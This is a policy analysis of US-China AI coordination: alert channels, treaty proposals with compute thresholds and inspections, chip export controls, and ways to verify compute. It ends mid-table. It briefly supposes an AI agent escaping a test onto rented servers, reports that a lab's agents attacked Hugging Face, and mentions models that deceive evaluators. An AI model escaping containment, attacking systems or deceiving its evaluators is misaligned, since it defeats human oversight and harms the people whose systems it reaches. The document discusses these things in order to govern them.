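The next opportunity is the summit of the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of major economies, near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reports that Trump has said Xi will attend. The main themes are deregulation, energy security and new technologies, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026). In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) described an agenda that the United States had hollowed out. Any progress on AI is therefore more likely to come from a private meeting of the two presidents than from the G20 itself.

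### The route of an alert

Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and starts running on rented servers in several countries, including China. For the Chinese government to hear about it through the new channel, the company has to notice the escape, tell the US government and persuade officials there that it is serious. Those officials then have to decide to warn their Chinese counterparts, and the warning has to reach someone who can act on it.

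The first delay occurs within the lab. In July, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face nine days after it began. Even an immediate alert on 20 July would have been too late to prevent any of the damage, though it might have helped others look for traces of the same agents.

The alert would most likely stall at the next step. No US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. Some states have passed reporting laws, but a report to a state agency would still have to reach the federal officials who run the channel. Two federal bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord doesn't require reports to regulators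 either, and sets no deadlines for them. The company might volunteer the information, as OpenAI did in July, but its lawyers, concerned about lawsuits, could reasonably advise it to wait until it had all the facts.

If the company did report the incident, someone in government would have to judge how bad it was. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October, is working on ways to report breaches and other AI incidents, but it isn't a regulator and can't enforce its recommendations. The main federal testing centre, CAISSI, has an annual budget of $15 million. Lee and Hedlin compare this with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, even though American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one. If CAISSI spent its whole budget on testing the American models, it would have about $250,000 for each, so it might well have to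 rely on the company's account of what happened.

Officials would then have to choose between warning Beijing and protecting a secret. A useful warning would describe how the agent got out and which weakness it exploited, but a rival could use that information to attack unpatched systems. Bessent's proposed test is whether the incident qualifies as a national security event, which each government would judge by its own standard. Intelligence agencies may most want to keep secret the incidents that are most worth reporting.

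Even if the message reaches He Lifeng's team, finding and shutting down the agent could require several agencies to cooperate on a problem that none of them fully understands. Responsibility for AI in China is spread across the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the planning commission, the science ministry and other bodies. Lee and Hedlin find that some of these lack technical capacity, and that many of the best-qualified experts work at private research institutes with no right to demand access to a company's models or records.

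An alert from a Chinese company would face different obstacles. The government has broad authority over technology companies and has already sent officials into laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models, so it would probably have less trouble getting the facts from a company that knew them. But the same divided oversight could slow the decision to pass them on, and Beijing would have as much reason as Washington to hide a weakness.

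In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue to address several of these delays. Its members would agree on definitions and notification procedures, exchange information routinely and review incidents. The proposal is modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both countries benefit. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before an emergency.

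These proposals would improve communication between the two governments, but governments can't share information they never receive. Lee and Hedlin are therefore right to prioritize domestic reforms, which don't need the other government's consent: binding test requirements in the United States, auditors whom the companies neither choose nor pay, and a closer match between authority and expertise in China.

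### Chinese rules and American practice

China has gone further than the United States in putting the risks of advanced AI into official documents. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from a national cybersecurity standards committee, lists as risks models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. It also recommends that developers check safety during training. But Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the framework is guidance, and it gives no outside evaluator a legal right to continuing access.

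In China, the binding Interim Measures for Generative AI Services apply when a company offers such a service to the public on the mainland. Some providers must pass a security assessment and file details with the authorities before launch, and after launch they have duties such as labelling AI-generated content. Regulators may also inspect the training data and algorithms behind a service. No federal rule in the United States gives the government this access to information about training, but in China the access depends on the company serving the public. A Chinese equivalent of the unreleased research model behind the Hugging Face attack might therefore fall outside these rules.

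Lee and Hedlin write that China's Cyberspace Administration recently required safety tests, traceable models and protection against loss of control. They don't name the document that sets these requirements, which matters because Framework 3.0 covers some of the same ground but isn't legally binding. China has clearly moved towards closer supervision, but it is less clear which requirements a company could be punished for ignoring.

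The US federal government relies mainly on companies' own safety policies, the voluntary Accord and whatever testing the companies allow. METR, an outside evaluator, can follow Anthropic's work from the inside, a kind of access that Chinese rules do not provide for. American evaluators may therefore see more of a cooperative company than Chinese regulators do. But METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, and Chinese regulators have more power over companies that are unwilling to cooperate.

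Both approaches weaken when a developer publishes a model's parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. Zhao points out that such a release may not clearly count as offering a service to the public, and the developer can't recall the copies. Lee and Hedlin see a possible template in a framework from the Chinese developer Z.ai and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing. It sorts models into three zones. A green model is safe to publish in full. The developer releases a yellow model in stages, limits it to approved researchers or keeps it on its own servers while studying the risks of publishing the weights. The developer holds back a red model until a review is complete. The check comes before publication because afterwards it would be too late, and a similar scheme would suit American developers of open models just as well.

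The two governments' shared concerns are more useful to the dialogue than the similarities between their laws. Zhao expects cooperation to be easiest on incident notification, uncontrollable agents and misuse by criminals or other non-state groups. The two countries can identify an escaped agent without adopting each other's rules, provided they agree on what counts as one.

### The United Nations, the testing institutes and the summits

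The widest forum is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all member states and also brings in companies, scientists and civil society groups. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 together with the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals, not as government delegates. The panel assesses evidence on risks and opportunities, and the Dialogue discusses its reports. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) explain in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the Dialogue meets for two days each year and does not negotiate binding texts. The UN scheduled the first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva and the second for May 2027. It provided no new money from its regular budget, so the process depends on voluntary contributions and existing staff.

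Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to produce a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared categories of risk and thresholds for disclosure. This could supply some of the definitions that the channel between the US and China lacks. They also argue that only the UN can give global rules enough legitimacy, because 118 countries take part in none of the existing international initiatives on AI governance. But American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. Countries without frontier developers can help write a standard, but they have little means of applying it to those developers if Washington rejects it. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that it would.

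Government testing bodies have a smaller and more technical forum, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched in November 2024. Its members compare testing methods and carry out joint exercises, which helps institutes decide whether to trust each other's results. The gap between the British and American budgets shows how unequal the members' capacity is. The network can't compel a company to submit a model, and China is not a founding member. China also has no obvious institute to represent it, since Lee and Hedlin find no central, specialised body there with a mandate comparable to CAISSI's.

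At the first AI summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States, China, the European Union and 26 other countries signed a declaration that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm from frontier AI. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, promised to publish safety policies with thresholds for severe risk. Such agreement proved hard to repeat. The American and British governments declined to sign the final declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, and the next host, India, shifted the emphasis towards the uses of AI and access to it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) finds the United States and China moving further apart this year.

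The summits have no permanent staff and no way to enforce what participants sign. Their most practical result is probably the set of promises that American and Chinese companies made in Seoul. Companies can agree to such promises quickly because the promises require very little, and companies can still rewrite their policies later, as Anthropic did in February.

### Chip controls as coordination against a rival

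The most forceful coordination between governments today aims to keep the partners ahead of China. The United States uses export controls, which require a government licence for selling certain goods abroad, to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. It needs help from allies because Dutch and Japanese companies make essential chipmaking equipment. The supply-chain accord among nine governments that the Financial Times reported in November 2026 is part of the same effort. Given this aim, the Chinese government has no reason to see the arrangement as shared restraint.

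On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls with a rule that restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers, including those they could rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it can buy under licence, because it is building its own supply. Mint reports that the National Security Council and Bessent's department, the Treasury, directed and wrote the rule, which came out in the same week that he promoted an AI dialogue with China's government.

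Amodei has made the best-known argument that controls help a wider agreement. He reasons that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, so a larger lead gives them more room to be careful. Controls could also keep the number of frontier developers small, which would leave fewer parties to persuade. Washington could also offer to relax the controls in return for limits it can check.

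In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that the US would ever use a larger lead to slow down. She asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. Evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet American commentators kept describing China as catching up. If the fear of losing doesn't depend on the measured gap, a larger gap won't reduce it, and "get ahead first" becomes a permanent reason not to slow down. A supporter of Amodei's argument could answer this by naming in advance the lead at which American companies would begin to slow, which the argument so far doesn't specify.

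Controls may also affect how China interprets safety proposals. Amodei combined his call for pacing with demands to block chip sales to China and prevent the theft of model weights. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the competitive effects of such a package as well as its safety benefits. When a reporter asked in September about the calls to slow down, a foreign ministry spokesman objected to "threat narratives" and vicious competition, but took no position on any particular mechanism. Controls also encourage China to develop chips that the US can't restrict, which would weaken Washington's bargaining power over time. Bessent believes Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, but he has reason to take that view as an American official defending the policy.

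The events of November provide some evidence for each side of the argument. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, yet Xi received Trump with unusual warmth a few days later. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* suggests that Beijing was trying to prevent further controls by staying close to Trump. Pressure over chips hasn't stopped the two governments from talking. But so far China has been asked only to share information and endorse human control. Under a limit on training, China would have to stop while it is behind, following rules proposed by the country that is restricting its computing power, and it has much less reason to accept that.

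## Proposed agencies and treaties

None of the existing channels gives anyone the power to stop a training run in another country, but some of the institutions that researchers have proposed would. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models by function. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) covers many of the same functions with four institutions, because one institution can perform several.

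### What an international body could do

A scientific consensus-building body gathers experts to assess the evidence and leaves decisions to governments. The usual example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the UN's new scientific panel on AI already does some of this work. Other proposals add a standard database of incidents and a register of the most important AI systems. Critics cited by Maas and Villalobos doubt that the climate panel is a good precedent, because almost two decades of international assessments came before it and because researchers who study digital technologies often can't get the data they need from companies.

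Two models concern rules. Bodies for political consensus-building, such as the G7 or the AI summits, help governments agree on informal norms, and bodies for policy coordination make national regulations compatible. Ho and colleagues propose an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would do both. It would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its main difficulties would be keeping up with the technology and persuading countries to join. Robert Trager and others propose a similar body that would certify countries instead of companies. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

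The remaining models, apart from enforcement, are emergency response, joint research and the sharing of benefits. The alert channel that Washington and Beijing have promised is a modest attempt at emergency response. For research, Ho and colleagues suggest an AI Safety Project that would give leading scientists computing power and access to advanced models. But companies might refuse access, and the project might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where they are most useful. A Frontier AI Collaborative would share benefits by bringing advanced systems to countries that lack them, as the alliance Gavi does with vaccines. But a system that can help a country's chemists develop medicines may also help someone make a weapon.

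Most of these functions would do little about rivalry between countries. Ho and colleagues match functions to goals and identify only two that clearly help with it: monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. Both belong to the enforcement model, which matters most for a limit on training.

### The nuclear precedent

The best-known template for enforcement is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and uses inspections and other measures, called safeguards, to check that countries don't divert nuclear material and facilities to weapons. Part of its influence comes from a separate agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members restrict nuclear exports to countries that don't comply with the safeguards.

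OpenAI's leaders called for a similar agency in May 2023. It would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. They expected companies to adopt its rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries to follow. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives countries a stronger reason to take part, by linking four institutions:

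1. National regulators assess the risk of each frontier training run in advance, check the developer's security, audit data centres and decide whether a model may be released.
2. An International AI Agency sets common standards, monitors whether countries apply them and widens access to the technology.
3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that meet the agency's standards.
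4. The United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs together with companies, in a joint project.

The third institution gives the agency most of its influence. Advanced chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. Many steps in making AI chips also depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries, whereas each nuclear-related product on the international control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

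For the same reason, the penalty would work poorly against the United States, which helps control the supply. It might not reach China on acceptable terms either. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such an agency would coordinate only one side of the rivalry. Belfield replies that export controls already cut China off, and that the agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access. That argument is weaker now that Washington licenses sales of some advanced chips to China, although published conditions for access would still be new. The proposal's national foundation has also weakened since Belfield wrote, because President Trump revoked the order that required American companies to report their largest training runs.

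Belfield answers three criticisms of the nuclear analogy, including that governments agreed about nuclear danger in 1957 but don't agree about AI. Belfield expects tests of new models to supply the missing evidence of danger. Two years of further testing and the break-in at Hugging Face have led the US and China to discuss incidents but not limits, so evidence may be necessary but not enough.

Another criticism is that AI is software, so inspectors can't count it as they count fuel rods. Belfield accepts this for finished models but not for their training. By 2030, training a frontier model could take 10,000 times as much computation as training OpenAI's GPT-4 did, and draw five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. This reply is convincing only while the most dangerous models need enormous sites, and Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread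 over many locations, would weaken the scheme.

The last criticism is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that most assessments consider it a success. But what counts as success with nuclear weapons may not be good enough for superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, accept that the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb, and Scher and colleagues think that even one such exception would be intolerable with superintelligence. The IAEA also took thirteen years to agree on its model rules for inspections, which is a long time given how fast AI is developing.

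### One training run under the 2025 draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers AI developers unlikely to make superintelligence safe before they build it. Their draft agreement would create a Coalition Technical Body to run inspections and an Executive Council to oversee it. At first the council would have two members, the United States and China. The draft sets these limits on training:

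- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, members prohibit it.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model freely.
- For models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, members prohibit further training above 10²³ FLOP.

The upper limit is slightly lower than the computation used to train some strong models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

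Suppose a company in a member country wants to train a translation model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Its government must first report the plan to the technical body and provide the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. The body's staff examine this material under supervision. An American and a Chinese inspector then check on site that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. Both must approve the run in writing, and either can demand changes. During training, the body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

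If the company continues past 10²⁴ FLOP and its government finds out, the government must halt the run and report it. The run may resume only with the technical body's approval. Another member that suspects the government of hiding the breach can file a formal complaint. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The complaining government can then ask the council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the council approves, the host country must grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it.

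If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend what the draft calls protective actions, which might include disabling the chips.

These deadlines are short for diplomacy, but they give a large data centre enough time for a major training run. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At the same speed per chip, a site with 100,000 H100s would take less than three hours. In the six days allowed for an explanation and access, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the training computation that Belfield gives for GPT-4. The complaint procedure can therefore be used to punish a breach but would be too slow to prevent one, so prevention depends on the inspectors and instruments already at the site.

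The council's voting rule is a more serious weakness. A challenge inspection needs consensus, so the United States and China can each block an inspection of its own territory. To partly make up for this, the draft has both governments run their own checks and gives them everything the technical body learns. A smaller country would face a powerful inspectorate, but if the United States or China broke the rules, the other would have to rely mainly on its own intelligence and threats.

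### The clauses on chips and research

The limits on training would be hard to enforce if countries could hide their chips. Members would therefore have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a facility known to the technical body. Owners could keep the chips, but members would have to update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. The body would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and members would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement. The council could limit yearly production so that no member could build up the capacity to advance rapidly after withdrawing.

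The draft's most unusual clauses restrict research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, allow training outside monitored sites, or improve AI chips. Specialised work in areas such as medicine or climate modelling remains unrestricted. Officials could check compliance by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff.

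They regret these restrictions but give a strong reason for them. In recent years, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a training run at the monitored threshold would produce a model as capable as one trained at the prohibited threshold today. A single invention can also bring the danger closer without warning. The transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the necessary computation by an estimated factor of 7.2. If changing circumstances make the existing rules dangerous, the head of the technical body can immediately change the thresholds and the boundaries of restricted research, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

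The same clauses could hold back alternative designs. A run above 10²² FLOP may use only approved techniques, and the technical body could extend the restrictions to other kinds of AI if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. A new design that needed a large run would need an exemption. The body's head can exempt activities judged safe, even above the upper limit, but either the United States or China can veto the exemption. An agreement meant to give researchers time could therefore make it harder for them to test a safer system at full size, unless its members agreed early on the terms for exemptions.

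One of the draft's assumptions may also be out of date. The draft focuses on training because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models weren't obviously capable of contributing much to the creation of superintelligence. They warn that once models can do a large part of AI development, an agreement would also have to control how people use them, which would require more invasive checks. Amodei said in September 2026 that AI had begun to speed up its own development, so such controls may already be necessary.

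### A treaty that pauses development only on evidence of danger

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty. Developers could train models of any size unless examiners found an unacceptable risk. Its main provisions are:

- Government AI safety institutes set a compute threshold, revise it when necessary and may add other measures of risk.
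- Public examiners with access to a model's inner workings test every model above the threshold at intervals during development.
- If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, member governments make sure that development pauses.
- Auditors, who may come from accredited private firms, examine each developer's security and risk management.
- Cloud companies verify who their customers are and report how much computation they use.
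- Members track chips and inspect sites to check that the others comply.

The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models and, unlike several other proposals, would not exempt an international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes set the compute threshold. The proposals they review put it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range that shows how little agreement there is about the level at which models become dangerous.

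A conditional pause is easier to accept than a fixed ceiling because it imposes no limits until there is a problem. But it relies heavily on the tests. Britain's institute has said that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe, and examiners can't anticipate every way a model might cause harm. The treaty is also ambiguous about inconclusive results. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which suggests that an inconclusive result requires a pause. But they also write that a pause follows if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that development may continue after an inconclusive result. The final text would have to specify which rule applies, because many results are likely to be inconclusive.

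Countries would also have to agree on whose tests count. National security rules may prevent an institute from examining the inner workings of foreign models, so they would need to recognise each other's results. China would have to trust tests of OpenAI's models by CAISI, the small American testing centre, and the United States would first need a clear Chinese counterpart.

### How a limit should end

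A government is more likely to accept a limit if it knows how the limit will end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compared eight treaties or groups of treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none had specific criteria for declaring its purpose achieved. The treaties mostly regulate what happens when a country wants to leave before that point.

Finke assumes a limit on training computation that the parties raise in stages. A good condition for raising it would reflect the real risk (accuracy), leave no doubt about whether the parties have met it (verifiability), allow countries to change their minds (sovereignty), and resemble something that has worked before (precedent). Finke considers accuracy the most important and rates the options as follows.

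| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
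| Conditions decided later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Preparedness here covers both AI safety research and society's ability to cope with effects such as cyberattacks and job losses. It is the most accurate condition, but nobody knows how to measure it well. It also requires the parties to agree on the purpose of the limit. A breakthrough in alignment might satisfy a government worried about rogue AI but would not satisfy one worried about unemployment.

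Finke therefore recommends a limit of five years, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the parties can't agree on them, they may extend the limit by two years or end it. A party could withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

Scher and colleagues would keep their limits until researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems, which might take decades. Finke's fixed term is easier to sign, but a political deadlock could end the limit before anyone had concluded that it was safe to continue. The limit could also lose its effect before the term ends, because it restricts computation but not better methods. If the threefold yearly improvement continued for five years, a given ability would need about 1/240 of the original computation.

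The notice period has a similar problem. Finke bases it on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, about four months, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. But the United States and China already have large data centres, so either could give notice, prepare during the four months, and begin a prohibited run the day the notice period ended. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

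### Power, lost benefits and enforcement against great powers

A regime that tracks chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues concede this but consider the alternative worse, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology. Narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries could limit abuse of the inspections. These points are a fair answer to people who prefer an unrestricted race, but a weaker one to people who prefer lighter regulation, such as audits without surveillance of individual scientists.

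Countries would also have unequal power. Belfield expects complaints like those about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets only some countries have a dangerous technology. The two-member council in the 2025 draft is open to the same complaint. Scher and colleagues reply that a small council can adapt the rules quickly and could admit other influential countries. But every new member would also gain a veto.

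The second objection is that limiting AI development means losing some of its benefits. Finke assumes that unrestricted development would bring a substantial and lasting increase in economic growth, so the loss could be large. Under the 2025 draft, people could keep using existing models, and developers could build specialised ones for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. That would preserve much of AI's current value but not what future general-purpose models might add. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, but someone who thought the chance was far lower could reasonably prefer the conditional treaty.

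The hardest objection to answer is that no agency can force the United States or China to comply. Finke assumes that the material penalties for a great power would be minor and that it would comply mainly to protect its reputation. Hardware that lets each party switch off the others' AI chips might help, but Finke doesn't count on it. Scher and colleagues place more hope in self-interest. A government that believed superintelligence would kill everyone would have little reason to cheat, and chips concentrated in known places would be easier for a rival to disable.

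That argument works only if both governments hold the belief. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither was worried enough to agree to a halt, so they proposed starting with transparency and confidence-building, and adding restrictions as political support grows. Trump's rejection in Shenzhen of "globalist regulation" suggests that Washington still isn't worried enough. The alert channel between Washington and Beijing could be one of the early steps, though it wouldn't place inspectors in either country's data centres.

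## How compliance could be verified

In September 2026 David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, argued on Fox News against slowing down alongside China. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Verification means checking whether the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. Sacks is largely right about small, hidden clusters of chips, but his claim is weaker for the large data centres where companies train frontier models, because inspectors could count the chips there and, if necessary, confirm that they are off.

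### From a promise to a checkable claim

A promise to train nothing dangerous gives an inspector nothing to measure. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is better, but a government still has to turn it into claims about particular machines. It might declare that:

- a list covers all its data centres above a certain size
- each site contains a stated number of chips
- the chips ran only the listed jobs last month
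- no job used more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but it is much harder to show that no chips are hidden elsewhere. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) calls this problem the asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims.

Some of the claims to be verified concern the content of the work. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* suggests checking that a training run uses the agreed code and data, or that the model a company uses for its own research has passed certain tests. Amodo builds verification tools and wants governments and companies to decide which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

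*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European Union and the United States have relied on developers to report how much computation they use for training, with no independent technical way to confirm the figures. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that self-reporting can't replace outside oversight.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be monitored. That requires bringing new chips into the monitored system, finding existing chips outside it, and making sure that nobody uses monitored chips to violate the agreement. They compared eight proposals and found that these focus mostly on chips that are already monitored.

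### Keeping count of new chips

Tracking can start at the factory because chipmaking depends on so few companies. Taiwan's TSMC, for example, produces almost all advanced logic chips. A register would record each new AI chip's location from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. A factory that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop production. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a register of chip locations.

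Someone also has to check that each chip is at its registered location. An inspector can visit and compare serial numbers, but a remote check is cheaper. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

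*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. These would establish whether chips stay in authorised places, whether the buyers are legitimate and whether anyone uses the chips for a prohibited purpose. Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. But an agreement between the United States and China would require checks on both countries. China could not use American checks on exported chips to monitor data centres in the United States, and those checks don't cover the chips that China makes for itself. China would probably have to admit inspectors to its chip factories, and the United States would have to register chips at home.

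Koopmanschap and Barten consider this task feasible today, since in the worst case the few factories could stop production. They don't expect anyone to be able to build a secret factory for frontier chips in the coming years. They looked only at technical feasibility, though, and stopping the world's supply of AI chips would be an enormous political and commercial decision.

### Finding the chips that already exist

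A register started today would miss the chips already sold. Owners would declare most of these when they joined the system, and inspectors would have to look for the rest. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But knowing who owns the chips isn't enough to locate them, and the large sites Epoch has catalogued hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. An actual hidden cluster would almost certainly be much smaller, because a million chips would draw about a gigawatt of power, which would be hard to hide.

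Heat makes large sites hard to hide. The table counts chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power.

| Chips at the site | Power | Visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

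One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than open research. A power company would easily notice a constant load of 10 megawatts in its electricity records, but the load could come from a smelter or cryptocurrency mine instead of a data centre.

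These figures are for a site that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think one with close to 100,000 would be hard to conceal.

Builders, suppliers and staff could report a data centre that satellites miss. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests copying the American programme for reporting financial crime, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties the authorities collect and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An agreement could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Such rewards should work best for large projects, because small sites employ fewer people who might talk.

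### Checking what known chips do

Inspectors who know where the chips are can keep them switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the reliable last resort, since an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. Keeping the chips off is also expensive, because the same chips serve existing models to customers. David (in Somerville), a blogger who says he is not an expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better verification tools, the data centres could restart for permitted work.

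Some of those tools monitor the chips from outside. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras can confirm that nobody has moved or rewired the equipment. Meters can record power use and network traffic, which differ between training a model and serving a finished one. Ansari reports that programs using such signals have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where operators cooperated. Researchers haven't systematically tested these programs against operators who disguise training.

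For stronger evidence, inspectors could check samples of the computation itself. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that works roughly like this:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data that passes between machines in the data centre.
2. The system computes a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, and commits the operator to these codes.
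3. Inspectors choose records at random, after it is too late to change them.
4. A computer with no outside connection compares the chosen records with the work that the operator declared.
5. A further barrier limits what information leaves that computer.

Random sampling keeps the cost down. Suppose an operator has falsified 1% of the records, and a check always exposes a false one. Then 300 checks find at least one with probability

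1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If only one record in 10,000 is false, the same 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore much more likely to expose a large forbidden run than a small forbidden experiment among a lot of permitted work.

Proof of training applies a similar idea to a whole training run. The developer regularly saves copies of the partly trained model and records the data used. An inspector later repeats some training segments and checks that each leads from one saved copy to the next. This would show that the declared process produced the model. But Ansari notes that current versions are not provably secure, and nobody has a system that could handle a frontier run at acceptable cost.

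Other methods build the check into the chip. Many recent chips contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents even the chip's owner can't read. It can issue a signed statement of which program ran. Ansari reports that the versions on AI chips don't yet support jobs that span several chips, so they can't be used to verify a run on thousands of them. Another design would put a meter on the chip that counts operations and stops the chip when its licence runs out. In one proposal, 10,000 small security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each would take up only about 0.5% of an H100's transistors, but no one has built the blocks or tested them against a physical attack.

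### What is ready and what is still research

Ansari sorted 20 hardware-related mechanisms by readiness. Some appear at more than one level because a simple version is ready before a secure one. The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, so secret government research could be further ahead.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
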